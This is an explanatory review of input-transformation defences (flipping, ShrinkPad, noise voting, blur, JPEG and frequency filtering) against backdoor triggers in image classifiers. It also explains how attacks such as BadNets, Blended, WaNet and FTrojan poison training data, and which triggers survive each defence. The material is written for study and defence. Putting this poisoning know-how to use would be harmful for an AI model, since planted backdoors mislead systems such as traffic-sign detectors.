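# Input Transformation Defences Against Backdoor Triggers in Image Classifiers

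## What is a backdoor trigger, and what can a defender change?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of traffic sign. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in the network. The backdoored model handles ordinary images about as well as one without a backdoor, but when an image contains a pattern the attacker chose (the trigger), the model returns a class the attacker also chose (the target class). Some defences search the network for a backdoor or try to remove it. Input transformation defences leave the network unchanged and alter each image before it is classified, for instance by shrinking, blurring or rebuilding it, aiming to disable the trigger while keeping the rest of the image recognisable.

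### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated a backdoor attack in *BadNets*. They considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a network, so pays someone else to train it or downloads a trained one. The user tests the model on labelled images they kept back and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. This check cannot reveal a backdoor, because none of the user's images contains the trigger.

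To plant a backdoor, the attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the same small mark on each copy and labels the copies with the target class. The attacker adds these copies to the original images, and training proceeds as usual. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels. If the attacker has labelled stamped 7s as 3s, only the mark distinguishes them from the original 7s, so the network must respond to the mark to fit both sets of labels.

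Gu and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17% higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and they returned the false digit for at least 99.91% of the images with the trigger. In a second experiment, they trained a traffic-sign detector with triggers about the size of a Post-it note, and it classified more than 90% of the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

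Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, wrote the stamping step as a formula that covers many later attacks too:

x_p = (1 − α)·x + α·t

Here x is the original image, t is a trigger image of the same size and x_p is the poisoned result. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from pixel to pixel. With α = 1 inside a small square and α = 0 elsewhere, the trigger replaces only that square. With α = 0.1 everywhere, the trigger is blended faintly into the whole image. For example, a pixel of brightness 200 under a black trigger pixel (brightness 0) becomes 0.9 × 200 = 180. To use the backdoor later, the attacker adds the trigger to any image they want the model to misclassify.

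### Kinds of trigger

The BadNets trigger is a **patch**. It is local, meaning it occupies a small area, and static, meaning it has the same position and appearance in every poisoned training image.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a **faint overlay** as the trigger, an attack now usually called Blended. They mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise into photographs of faces, so the trigger covers the whole image. The success rate grows with the blend ratio α, so the attacker can keep α low in the training images, which somebody might inspect, and raise it at test time. Adding 115 poisoned photographs to about 600,000 was enough for a success rate above 80%, although the attacker knew neither the model nor the other training data.

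**Warping** moves existing pixels instead of mixing in new ones, so the stamping formula does not describe it. In the WaNet attack of Nguyen and Tran (2021), the attacker draws random displacements on a coarse grid, interpolates them smoothly across the image and bends every poisoned image in the same slight way. Networks trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn pixel-level side effects of the warping. Nguyen and Tran therefore added images with other random distortions and correct labels, which taught the network to respond to the one chosen warp. The attack succeeded on about 99% or more of the test images in each of four datasets.

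A **sample-specific** trigger differs from image to image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trained an encoder network to hide a short string, such as the name of the target class, in a picture as faint noise. The classifier learns to respond to the hidden string, but the noise depends on the picture, so a defender who compares triggered images will not find a common pixel pattern.

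In a **clean-label** attack, every poisoned image has a correct label, though the trigger itself may be visible. In the BadNets procedure, most poisoned images carry a visibly wrong label, which a human inspector may notice. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, stamped only images that already belonged to the target class. This alone hardly works, because the network can classify those images by their content without learning the mark. So they first distorted the images slightly to make the content harder to learn, and the network came to rely on the mark. They also repeated the mark in all four corners so that the random flips and crops common in training would not hide it. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that poisons just 0.05% of the training set. A defender who handles only test images never sees the training labels, but may have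 to remove the mark from four corners instead of one.

**Frequency-based** triggers alter the wave patterns that add up to an image. Low frequencies make up broad, even areas, and high frequencies make up edges and fine detail. FTrojan, the attack in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), changes one middle and one high frequency by a fixed amount in an image's colour channels, since the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. Converting the result back to pixels spreads a tiny change over the whole picture. The attack succeeded on 98.78% of images on average and reduced clean accuracy by 0.56%. An attacker has to compromise on frequency, because a smoothing filter can erase a high-frequency trigger, while a low-frequency trigger survives smoothing but becomes visible if it is strong. Another attack, FIBA, mixes the low-frequency parts of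 two images, according to *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023).

### What the defender controls

What a defender can change depends on what a third party supplied. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes three cases. A user who takes only training data from a third party can clean the data and controls every later step. A user who rents a training platform loses control of the training but can still modify the finished model. A user who takes a finished model may also be able to modify it, but not if they use it through a paid online service. All three users control the inference pipeline, the steps between receiving an image and reading off its class, and can add a step that changes the image.

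Recent papers differ in what else they allow the defender. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) assumes a purchased model with fixed weights and some unlabelled images of the kind it was trained on. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) assumes a black-box defence, in which the defender sends images to a service and sees only its predictions. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) is stricter still, giving the defender no weights, training data or clean examples. The defender also has no indication of which images carry a trigger, so must process all of them, but does need a separate image-tagging model that the attacker has not touched.

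Instead of changing the image, a defender with access to the weights can try to repair the model by retraining or pruning it. A defender can also look for suspicious images and reject them, which leaves those images unclassified. This may be good enough for a face-recognition door lock, since the door stays shut, but a car must still either stop or keep going when its classifier rejects an image of a stop sign. Purification is an input transformation that removes the trigger and keeps the content. It is meant for cases like the car, where the user needs the true class of every image.

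In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) compared all three remedies at the start of this research. Their triggers were whole images of the digit 4 in various computer fonts, rather than stamps. They trained ten handwritten-digit classifiers to label these printed 4s as a digit of the attacker's choice, and the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time.

- For rejection, they used decision trees that caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also turned away 12.2% of the legitimate digits.
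- For repair, they retrained the classifiers on 12,000 labelled digits, which cut the attack's success to 5.9%.
- For the third remedy they put an autoencoder in front of the classifier. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Having trained only on handwritten digits, it reproduced those well and distorted the printed ones. It disabled 90.2% of the triggers, while accuracy on legitimate digits fell from 97.77% to 95.41%.

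The autoencoder was the least effective of the three at stopping triggers, but the only one that required neither labels nor access to the weights. Li, Zhai and colleagues later retested the idea with ordinary patch triggers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of images, but clean accuracy fell by 5.5 and 6.6 percentage points on two network designs, evidently because colour photographs are harder to rebuild than digits.

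In the same period, other researchers were trying compression, smoothing and similar changes against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an honestly trained network misclassifies them. Defences against backdoors use many of the same tools, but a backdoor attacker can shape the network itself rather than only exploit its existing flaws. An attacker who expects a particular transformation can train the network to respond to triggers that have already undergone it, which is called an adaptive attack.

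### Three measures of success

Liu and colleagues counted a trigger as disabled when the classifier no longer returned the attacker's digit. Some of the rebuilt images were so distorted that a person could not tell which digit they showed. Such an image is useless to the attacker, but it is also useless to the user. Assessing a purification method therefore takes three numbers:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly.
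- **Attack success rate** (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as Pr[f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target], where T adds the trigger, f is the model and y is the true class. The condition leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, because a correct answer on those would look like a successful attack.
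- **Recovered accuracy** is the share of triggered images that receive their true class after the defence.

Suppose a defender tests a backdoored model on 100 clean images and 100 triggered ones, none of them from the target class, with these invented results:

| | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct class | 94 | 88 |
| Triggered images, target class | 99 | 5 |
| Triggered images, true class | 1 | 60 |
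| Triggered images, some other wrong class | 0 | 35 |

The defence cuts the attack success rate from 99% to 5%, but recovered accuracy is only 60% because 35 images have moved from the attacker's class to another wrong class. Those 35 errors would still suit an attacker who only wants a stop sign to go unrecognised. If the transformation had removed the trigger perfectly, about 88 of the triggered images should have been classified correctly, in line with clean accuracy under the defence. The shortfall of 28 suggests that remains of the trigger still disturb the classifier, or that the defence damaged the triggered images more than the clean ones.

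Real results can look worse than this. Miah and Bi tested ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks the image and pads it back to its old size, on CIFAR-10 against SIG, a clean-label attack whose trigger is faint stripes. The attack success rate fell to 0.1%, but recovered accuracy was only 36.1%, against a clean accuracy of 74.2%. On a set of German traffic signs with the Blended trigger, ShrinkPad cut the attack success rate to 0.7%, but the trigger stopped working because the classifier could no longer recognise most images, with clean and recovered accuracy both at 5.5%.

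Miah and Bi's settings may have put ShrinkPad at a disadvantage, since Li, Zhai and colleagues, who devised it, measured clean accuracies of about 88% to 91% on CIFAR-10. But the gap between blocking an attack and recovering the right label also appears in one version of Miah and Bi's own method, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again with a neural network. It held the SIG attack's success rate to 1.1% but recovered only 51.6% of the triggered images.

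The abbreviation "BA" also means different things in different papers. In the survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues and in the work of Chen and colleagues, it stands for benign accuracy, which is clean accuracy. *Mask and Restore* (2023) uses "CA" for clean accuracy and "BA" for accuracy on triggered images, which Miah and Bi call "PA". The row for the undefended model usually shows which meaning applies. A BA of 80% or 90% in that row must be clean accuracy, while a BA of 0.9% beside an attack success rate of 98.9%, as in one *Mask and Restore* result, can only be accuracy on triggered images.

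## Why does moving or shrinking a trigger often disable it?

The BadNets patch is static, so the network sees only one version of it in training. Li and colleagues, whose stamping formula appears above, tested what happens when the patch in a test image differs slightly from the one in training. Based on the results, they proposed flipping or shrinking the image as defences, both of which take very little computation.

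### Moving and darkening the patch

Researchers planted a backdoor in two common network designs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images. The trigger was a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. When they moved the square 2 to 3 pixels at test time, less than a tenth of the image's width, attack success fell from 100% to below 50%.

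Li and colleagues then left the square in its corner and changed the brightness of its grey pixels, which was 128 in training on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening them reduced attack success sharply, while brightening them made no difference. They could not derive a general rule from these results. Darkening probably reduced success because it erases the contrast between the square's grey and black pixels, whereas brightening increases it.

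A defender cannot easily use the effect of darkening because they do not know which pixels to darken. When Li and colleagues randomly varied the brightness of whole test images by up to 40%, the BadNets attack still succeeded every time on ResNet-34, so they concentrated on the trigger's location.

How much a trigger's location matters depends on the images. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) found that a patch stayed effective over a fairly broad region around its original position on CIFAR-10, but only very close to that position on MNIST.

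### Why a network learns where the trigger is

This sensitivity is surprising at first, because both designs are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. A filter that detects the patch in one corner should detect it anywhere.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed how convolutional networks can detect position. Near an edge, part of the filter extends past the image, and networks usually fill the missing values with zeros. Some of the filter's weights never reach the outermost pixels, so the filter can respond differently there than in the middle. They trained a network with a single 5×5 filter to tell whether an identical picture lay at the top left or the bottom right of an image, and it was always right. In deeper networks the effect reaches further inwards. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the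 two positions with a 128-pixel border around the image. By comparison, no pixel in a CIFAR-10 image is more than 16 pixels from an edge.

A network can learn a trigger's position as well as its pattern, and training with a static trigger does not discourage this. Li and colleagues stamped the patch after randomly cropping each training image, so the patch never moved. A network that responds to the pattern only when it sits against the bottom and right edges therefore fits the training labels as well as one that responds to it anywhere. Moving the patch inwards by 2 pixels also changes its surroundings, because image content replaces the zero padding on two of its sides.

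Turner and colleagues flipped and cropped the images after stamping them rather than before, which made a mark in one corner almost useless as a trigger in their clean-label attack. But if an attacker does get a network to learn a moving trigger, that trigger tolerates movement, and some adaptive attacks work this way.

*SFIBA* (2025) argues mathematically that a trigger no longer produces the target class once it is moved. The argument assumes that the classifier compares a new image with the training images pixel by pixel, which would make it more sensitive to the trigger's position than the CIFAR-10 networks that Riaz and Yu tested.

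### How flipping and ShrinkPad work

A defender cannot safely guess where the trigger is, so Li and colleagues transformed the whole image. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger designs, found that no trigger position or colour worked best for all datasets and networks.

**Flipping** mirrors the image from left to right. A 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner of a CIFAR-10 image moves to the bottom left corner, 29 pixels away, with its pattern reversed.

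**ShrinkPad** first shrinks the image by a few pixels with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. It then places the smaller image at a random position in a frame of the original size and fills the rest with zeros (black pixels).

Suppose the defender shrinks a 32×32 image to 28×28, leaving 4 spare columns and 4 spare rows in the original frame. Anywhere from 0 to 4 of the spare columns can go on the left, and anywhere from 0 to 4 of the spare rows can go on top, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible placements. A patch from the bottom right corner returns to that corner only when all the spare columns are on the left and all the spare rows are on top. If all placements are equally likely, this happens 4% of the time. In 21 of the 25 placements, the patch ends up at least 2 pixels out of place horizontally, vertically or both.

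Even in the one placement that returns the patch to its corner, interpolation has altered it. The patch was 3 pixels wide and is now 3 × 28/32 = 2.625 pixels wide. Say one row of it had brightness values of 255, 0 and 255, and the pixel to its left had a value of 100. Averaging along the row gives these last three pixels:

- 5/14 × 100 + 9/14 × 255 ≈ 200
- 3/14 × 255 + 11/14 × 0 ≈ 55
- 1/14 × 0 + 13/14 × 255 ≈ 237

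Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of nearby old pixels, with weights that depend on where the new pixel's centre falls among them. A row of white, black and white pixels in the trigger can become light grey, dark grey and nearly white, and averaging between rows blurs the pattern further.

Neither defence needs clean images, training or access to the weights. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) timed ShrinkPad at roughly 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, but found that the accuracy ShrinkPad recovered varied widely between attacks and datasets.

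### The original results

Li and colleagues tested the defences on CIFAR-10 against three attacks. Their "Blended" trigger was the BadNets patch mixed into the same 3×3 area at 20% strength, not a whole-image overlay like the Hello Kitty cartoon. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Network | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
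| BadNets | VGG-19 | 100 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| BadNets | ResNet-34 | 100 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Blended | VGG-19 | 100 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Blended | ResNet-34 | 100 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Label-consistent | VGG-19 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Label-consistent | ResNet-34 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |

Shrinking images by 4 pixels kept every attack's success rate below 5%, while shrinking them by 2 left rates between 15% and 67%. This is partly because shrinking by 2 pixels allows only 3 × 3 = 9 placements of the image, so a corner patch returns to its exact place 11% of the time. BadNets succeeded more often than that, which suggests that the patch also worked from some neighbouring positions. Shrinking by 4 pixels allows 25 placements, so the patch returns to its place 4% of the time, but BadNets succeeded on only about 1.5% of images. The patch must usually have failed even when it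 returned to its corner, presumably because the stronger interpolation had changed it too much.

Flipping did nothing against the label-consistent attack because its four corner marks are mirror images of one another, so flipping swaps the left and right marks and leaves the same trigger in place. The four marks may also explain why this attack survived ShrinkPad somewhat better than the others. Four of the possible placements return a mark to its original corner, compared with one for a trigger with a single corner mark. No placement restores all four marks, because shrinking brings them closer together.

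Flipping reduced clean accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, and shrinking by 4 pixels reduced it by 2.5 to 4.3 points, though later papers measured much larger losses for ShrinkPad. Li and colleagues gave no figures for recovered accuracy, but two of their findings suggest that ShrinkPad often restored the true class. In triggered images processed with ShrinkPad, the pixels that most influenced the output lay mainly on the object instead of the patch. Across 100 test images, the most important routes through the network also resembled those for the clean versions.

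Photographing an image can have the same effect as these defences. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from different distances, which changed the position and size of the patch. The ordinary BadNets attack failed on the photographs. The Post-it note trigger of Gu and colleagues did work in a photograph, probably because road signs appear at many positions and sizes in training pictures, so the position and size of a trigger on a sign vary too.

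### Triggers that survive being moved

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSweep*, tested both defences on eight backdoored models, using 200 triggered images for each. The attack success rates, again in per cent, confirm the original results for plain corner squares but not for other triggers:

| Trigger | Images | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
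| Corner square | Celebrity faces | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Corner square | Traffic signs | 98.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Corner square, each class sent to the next | CIFAR-10 | 67.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Watermark across the image | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 88.0 | 100 |
| Watermark across the image | Celebrity faces | 100 | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| Faint adversarial perturbation | CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 73.5 |
| Adversarial pattern in a corner | CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

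On traffic signs, flipping also cut clean accuracy from 96.0% to 53.5%, probably because mirroring changes the appearance of many signs and turns "turn left" into "turn right".

The watermarks probably survived ShrinkPad because a large pattern still mostly overlaps its old position after moving a few pixels. Larger patches also keep some overlap. A 6×6 patch still overlaps its original area after moving 4 pixels in both directions, whereas a 3×3 patch no longer does after moving 3. When Miah and Bi used a 6×6 patch on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on 49.5% of images after ShrinkPad. In the same tests, WaNet's warp, which covers the whole image, still succeeded 59.2% of the time.

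The trigger in the last row of the table is a small pattern in a corner, so size cannot explain that result. Qiu and colleagues made the last two triggers the same way adversarial examples are made, and used the class that a clean network assigned to the trigger itself as the target class. A network may recognise such a pattern wherever it appears, much as it recognises an object.

But Li and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar trigger. They used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single noise pattern computed to mislead a clean network on many images. Flipping cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34, and ShrinkPad cut it to 12.4% and 6.2%. Neither paper explains the difference, so a defender cannot count on movement to disable an optimised trigger.

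### DeepSweep's search for better transformations

Qiu and colleagues found flipping and ShrinkPad too narrow, so they searched for a broader defence. They collected 71 image transformations, including distortions, filters, compression and noise, and tested each one on three of their eight attacks: the faint perturbation, the corner pattern and the watermark on faces. They discarded any transformation that reduced clean accuracy to below 70% on any of the three models, and kept the six that reduced attack success most.

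None of the six transformations was enough on its own. The best, a random combination of shifting, rotating and scaling, left an average attack success rate of 58.3%. Shrinking the image by a random amount of up to 20% and then padding it, a method similar to ShrinkPad, left a rate of 73.8%.

Qiu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the backdoored model, training it for five more epochs (passes through the data) on 10,000 clean images to which they had applied all six transformations. They then tried every combination of the six on incoming images. The best combination used three transformations, starting with two median filters, which replace each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and ending with the combined random shift, rotation and scaling.

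Their comparison shows what the fine-tuning contributed. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

| Defence | Faint perturbation | Corner pattern | Watermark on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Six transformations, no fine-tuning | 61.0 / 42.0 | 64.5 / 13.5 | 40.0 / 36.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.5 / 39.0 | 80.0 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 |
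| Fine-tuning and six transformations | 79.0 / 20.5 | 80.5 / 8.0 | 84.0 / 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning and three transformations | 81.0 / 18.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 |

With the same six transformations applied to incoming images, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 16 to 44 percentage points, because the model had learned to recognise distorted pictures. Fine-tuning also weakened the backdoor, and on its own it was more effective against these three attacks than the transformations alone. But it was not reliable without the transformations, as the corner-square trigger still succeeded on up to 100% of celebrity-face images.

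Across all eight attacks, the final combination reduced average attack success to 5.3%, with a clean accuracy of 83.1%. ShrinkPad had almost the same clean accuracy, 83.7%, but left attack success at 50.2%. The comparison favours DeepSweep because it also fine-tunes the model, which requires thousands of clean, labelled images and permission to change the weights. Qiu and colleagues did not report how the final three transformations perform without fine-tuning, which a defender with only black-box access would need to know.

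## When do noise, blur and compression remove a trigger?

Moving or shrinking an image often fails against triggers that cover all of it. A defender can instead lower the image's quality, hoping to damage the trigger more than the content. Random noise leaves the trigger in place but masks it with other changes. Blurring, downscaling and JPEG compression discard fine detail, including any trigger made of it.

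### How much noise hides a trigger?

A simplified calculation gives a sense of scale. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in each colour channel. The trigger t is the list of changes the attacker makes to those numbers. The defender then adds noise n, a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Now imagine a linear detector that knows the trigger exactly and, for the moment, also knows the image underneath, so that it can subtract it. The detector multiplies each remaining number by the matching number in t, adds up the results and divides by the trigger's norm ‖t‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes:

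score = t·(t + n) / ‖t‖ = ‖t‖ + (t·n) / ‖t‖

The first term is the signal. The second is random noise with standard deviation σ for any trigger, so the signal-to-noise ratio is ‖t‖/σ.

Take σ = 0.25, which is about 64 brightness levels on the usual scale of 255 and makes a photograph very grainy.

- A full-strength 3×3 colour patch changes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers by 1 each. Its norm is √27 ≈ 5.2, so the ratio is about 21.
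- A change of 0.02 (5 brightness levels) over a whole 32×32 colour image affects 3,072 numbers. Its norm is 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 1.1, so the ratio is about 4.

If the detector reports a trigger whenever the score exceeds half of ‖t‖, it almost never misses the patch and misses the faint change only about 1.3% of the time. The defender would need σ = 1.1, more than the full range from black to white, to reduce the ratio for the faint change to 1. Noise can therefore ruin a picture for a human viewer without hiding the trigger from a well-matched detector. The faint change remains detectable because it adds up over many pixels, and the small patch because it changes each of its pixels by a large amount.

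This calculation assumes that the image without the trigger is known. A real network doesn't have that image, so ordinary variation between images acts as further noise. Suppose the average brightness of the images has a standard deviation of 0.1. A trigger that adds 0.02 to every pixel value has a norm of 1.1, but it shifts the brightness by only a fifth of a standard deviation and would be hard to detect even without added noise. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is much easier to detect, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar.

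*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for variation among natural images when measuring how well a linear detector can separate triggered images from clean ones. The measure is ½ tᵀΣ⁻¹t, where t is the trigger and the matrix Σ records how pixel values vary together across natural images. Adding the defender's noise, with standard deviation σ, replaces Σ with Σ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. If natural images did not vary, the result would be ½(‖t‖/σ)².

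A network may also fail to learn the best detector for a trigger. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with just 20 poisoned images, using patterns that raised or lowered every pixel by 10 brightness levels. The patterns all had the same norm, about 2.2, but their success rates varied widely. A pixel-by-pixel checkerboard succeeded on 95.7% of test images, vertical stripes on 84.0%, horizontal stripes on 58.4% and a random arrangement of light and dark on 4.2%.

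Noise weakens both the trigger and the image content that competes with it to determine the classifier's prediction. A network trained on noise-free photographs may therefore stop recognising noisy ones before it stops responding to the trigger.

### Voting over noisy copies

Noise has worked against simple triggers. In *Backdoor Suppression in Neural Networks using Input Fuzzing and Majority Voting*, Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos (2020) proposed making several copies of each incoming image, adding different noise to each and returning the class the model predicts most often. They reasoned that an image contains many more genuine features than trigger features, so noise should disrupt the trigger before it disrupts the genuine features. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, classes input fuzzing as blind removal because the defender applies it to every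 model and image, whether or not they are suspicious.

It is hard to choose the noise without knowing the trigger. Sarkar and colleagues invented dummy triggers, such as a dot and a small pattern, and plotted the accuracy on images with these triggers against the amount of noise. They presumably planted the dummy triggers in a test model first, since a model does not respond to a trigger it has never learned. The best noise differed somewhat between dummy triggers, so they combined several of the best settings: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and noise applied to part of the image.

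Voting makes the outcome more consistent, but it does not weaken the trigger any further. Suppose the noise restores the true class in 60% of copies and leaves the target class in the other 40%. A vote over 11 copies then returns the true class about 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 copies about 98% of the time. If the percentages were reversed, voting would favour the attacker's target class just as strongly. Certified defences also combine noise with voting, but they add conditions under which they can prove a result.

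On images with triggers that had not been used to choose the noise, the method improved accuracy by 91.8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. It took at most 4.2 milliseconds when the copies ran in parallel and 97.3 milliseconds when they ran one after another. The calculation above may explain why MNIST was easier. A single bright pixel in a greyscale image has a norm of only 1, slightly less than the faint whole-image change, and a bold white digit on a black background remains readable under heavy noise. Colour photographs give the defender a narrower range of usable noise levels.

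Two of the same researchers later tested fuzzing on triggers that are neither small nor fixed. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used natural facial expressions and a photo app's filters as triggers for face-recognition models. They noted that fuzzing had reduced attack success to about 10% at most for small, fixed triggers. For the new triggers, they picked whichever noise worked best against the actual trigger, an advantage a real defender would lack.

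The results were much worse. For a filter that makes faces look younger, the noise returned all the triggered images to their original class, but clean accuracy fell from 94% to 54%. For a make-up filter, it restored 63% of the triggered images and reduced clean accuracy from 93% to 71%. For natural expressions such as a smile, it restored at most 20%, with clean accuracy between 22% and 26%. The noise worked against the "younger" filter mainly because it partly reversed the filter's smoothing of the face, rather than because it masked a weak signal. Adding the same noise to an unfiltered face only damages the image.

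Some later defences limit the damage by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the added noise before classification.

### Why fine detail is easiest to remove

Like the resizing in ShrinkPad, blur and downscaling average neighbouring pixels, so whether a trigger survives depends on its frequency.

Suppose a trigger changes the brightness along a row of pixels by +10, −10, +10, −10 and so on. Halving the image's width by averaging adjacent pairs of pixels erases this trigger, because the changes in each pair average to 0. If the pattern is twice as coarse (+10, +10, −10, −10), the changes average to +10 and −10, so the trigger survives at full strength. Enlarging the image again then restores much of the original pattern.

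Gaussian blur gives the nearest pixels the most weight. For a blur that spans 3 pixels and has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the weights along a row are about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. If a trigger changes three neighbouring pixels in a row by −10, +10 and −10, the blur leaves a change of about −1 at the middle pixel, a tenth of the original strength. Blurring the columns too reduces a checkerboard of single pixels to about 1% of its strength. A checkerboard of 2×2 squares keeps about 45% in each direction, or 20% overall, so this blur leaves the coarser pattern about 20 times as strong as the finer one.

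JPEG compression works directly on frequencies. It divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to the finest checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. At a step size of 50, a strength of 20 becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0 and removes the pattern. At a step size of 10, the same strength becomes 2, and the decoder restores it to 20. JPEG generally uses larger steps for finer patterns, to which the eye is less sensitive, and lower quality settings make all the steps larger.

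A solid patch several pixels wide is easier to see than fine detail but harder to remove, because blurring softens its edges but leaves most of its interior intact.

### Ten transformations compared

Miah and Bi began their work on Lite-BD with a small comparison of ways to damage and then restore an image. They used a ResNet-18 network and 100 random CIFAR-10 images, each with and without a trigger, and tested five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour shades in an image. The ten transformations were:

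- halving the image's size and enlarging it again
- blurring and then sharpening
- adding noise and then removing it with a conventional filter
- JPEG compression at quality 50
- median filtering
- random changes of colour
- elastic distortion
- rotating by 15 degrees and back
- cropping and restoring the size
- changing the perspective

Shrinking and enlarging reduced attack success most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening. This ranking is a useful first indication, but 100 images is a small sample. If an attack's true success rate after a transformation were 50%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 40% to 60%. Miah and Bi also fixed the strength of the transformations, so a milder blur or stronger compression might have changed the order. A transformation that does well on average across the five attacks could also fail completely against one of them.

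In a later test in the same work, on 1,000 images per attack, Miah and Bi measured the first step of their method by itself. This step shrinks each image and then enlarges it with a neural network. It left attack success at 4.0% for BadNets, 3.8% for Blended and 6.6% for WaNet. But it failed against SIG, whose faint stripes still succeeded on 95.3% of images, and against an attack with a deliberately smooth, low-frequency trigger, which succeeded on 94.4%.

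Wide stripes are the more likely reason that SIG survived downscaling, as a smooth trigger does. Miah and Bi attributed its survival to high-frequency components spread across the image, but halving an image should remove very fine stripes.

For triggers like these, Miah and Bi added a second step that removes one band of frequencies at a time. They split the image into its component waves, delete one band, convert the rest back into an image and run the model on it. If the predicted class changes, they assume the deleted band contained the trigger. If this happens with more than one band, they choose the one with the highest frequency, because removing it does the least harm to the image's content.

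On its own, this filtering reduced the success rate of SIG to 3.2% and of the low-frequency attack to 21.1%, with recovered accuracies of 63.2% and 68.9%. But BadNets and WaNet still succeeded on 98.2% of images. A small patch has sharp edges and a solid interior, which spread it over many frequencies, so deleting one band leaves most of the patch in place. Resizing and filtering fail on different triggers, so a defender who does not know the trigger has reason to use both.

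### Compression before training

The strongest evidence that compression can defeat invisible triggers concerns routine compression before training rather than compression used as a defence. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, pointed out that people usually compress image collections before storing or sending them. If an attacker adds a faint trigger to uncompressed images, little of it may be left when the victim starts training.

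When both clean and poisoned images were compressed with JPEG before training, FTrojan succeeded on only 10.8% of images with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. This frequency-based attack had succeeded on almost 99% of images in its original tests. BppAttack succeeded on 43.9% and WaNet on 73.3%. WaNet bends the image, which makes it less dependent on fine detail, but its success rate still varied with the network. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, it succeeded on just 17.4% of images.

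These figures probably overstate how well compressing images at test time works as a defence. In the experiments, compression weakened the trigger before the network could learn it, whereas a backdoored model has already learned the trigger at full strength. However, Li, Chen and Chen found that deleting the high frequencies from triggered test images also reduced attack success considerably.

Modifying the compression software to preserve the fine detail that contains FTrojan's trigger raised the attack's success rate on traffic signs to 89.3%. Compressing the images again with ordinary JPEG at quality 75, which is closer to the defender's case, reduced it to 17.9%.

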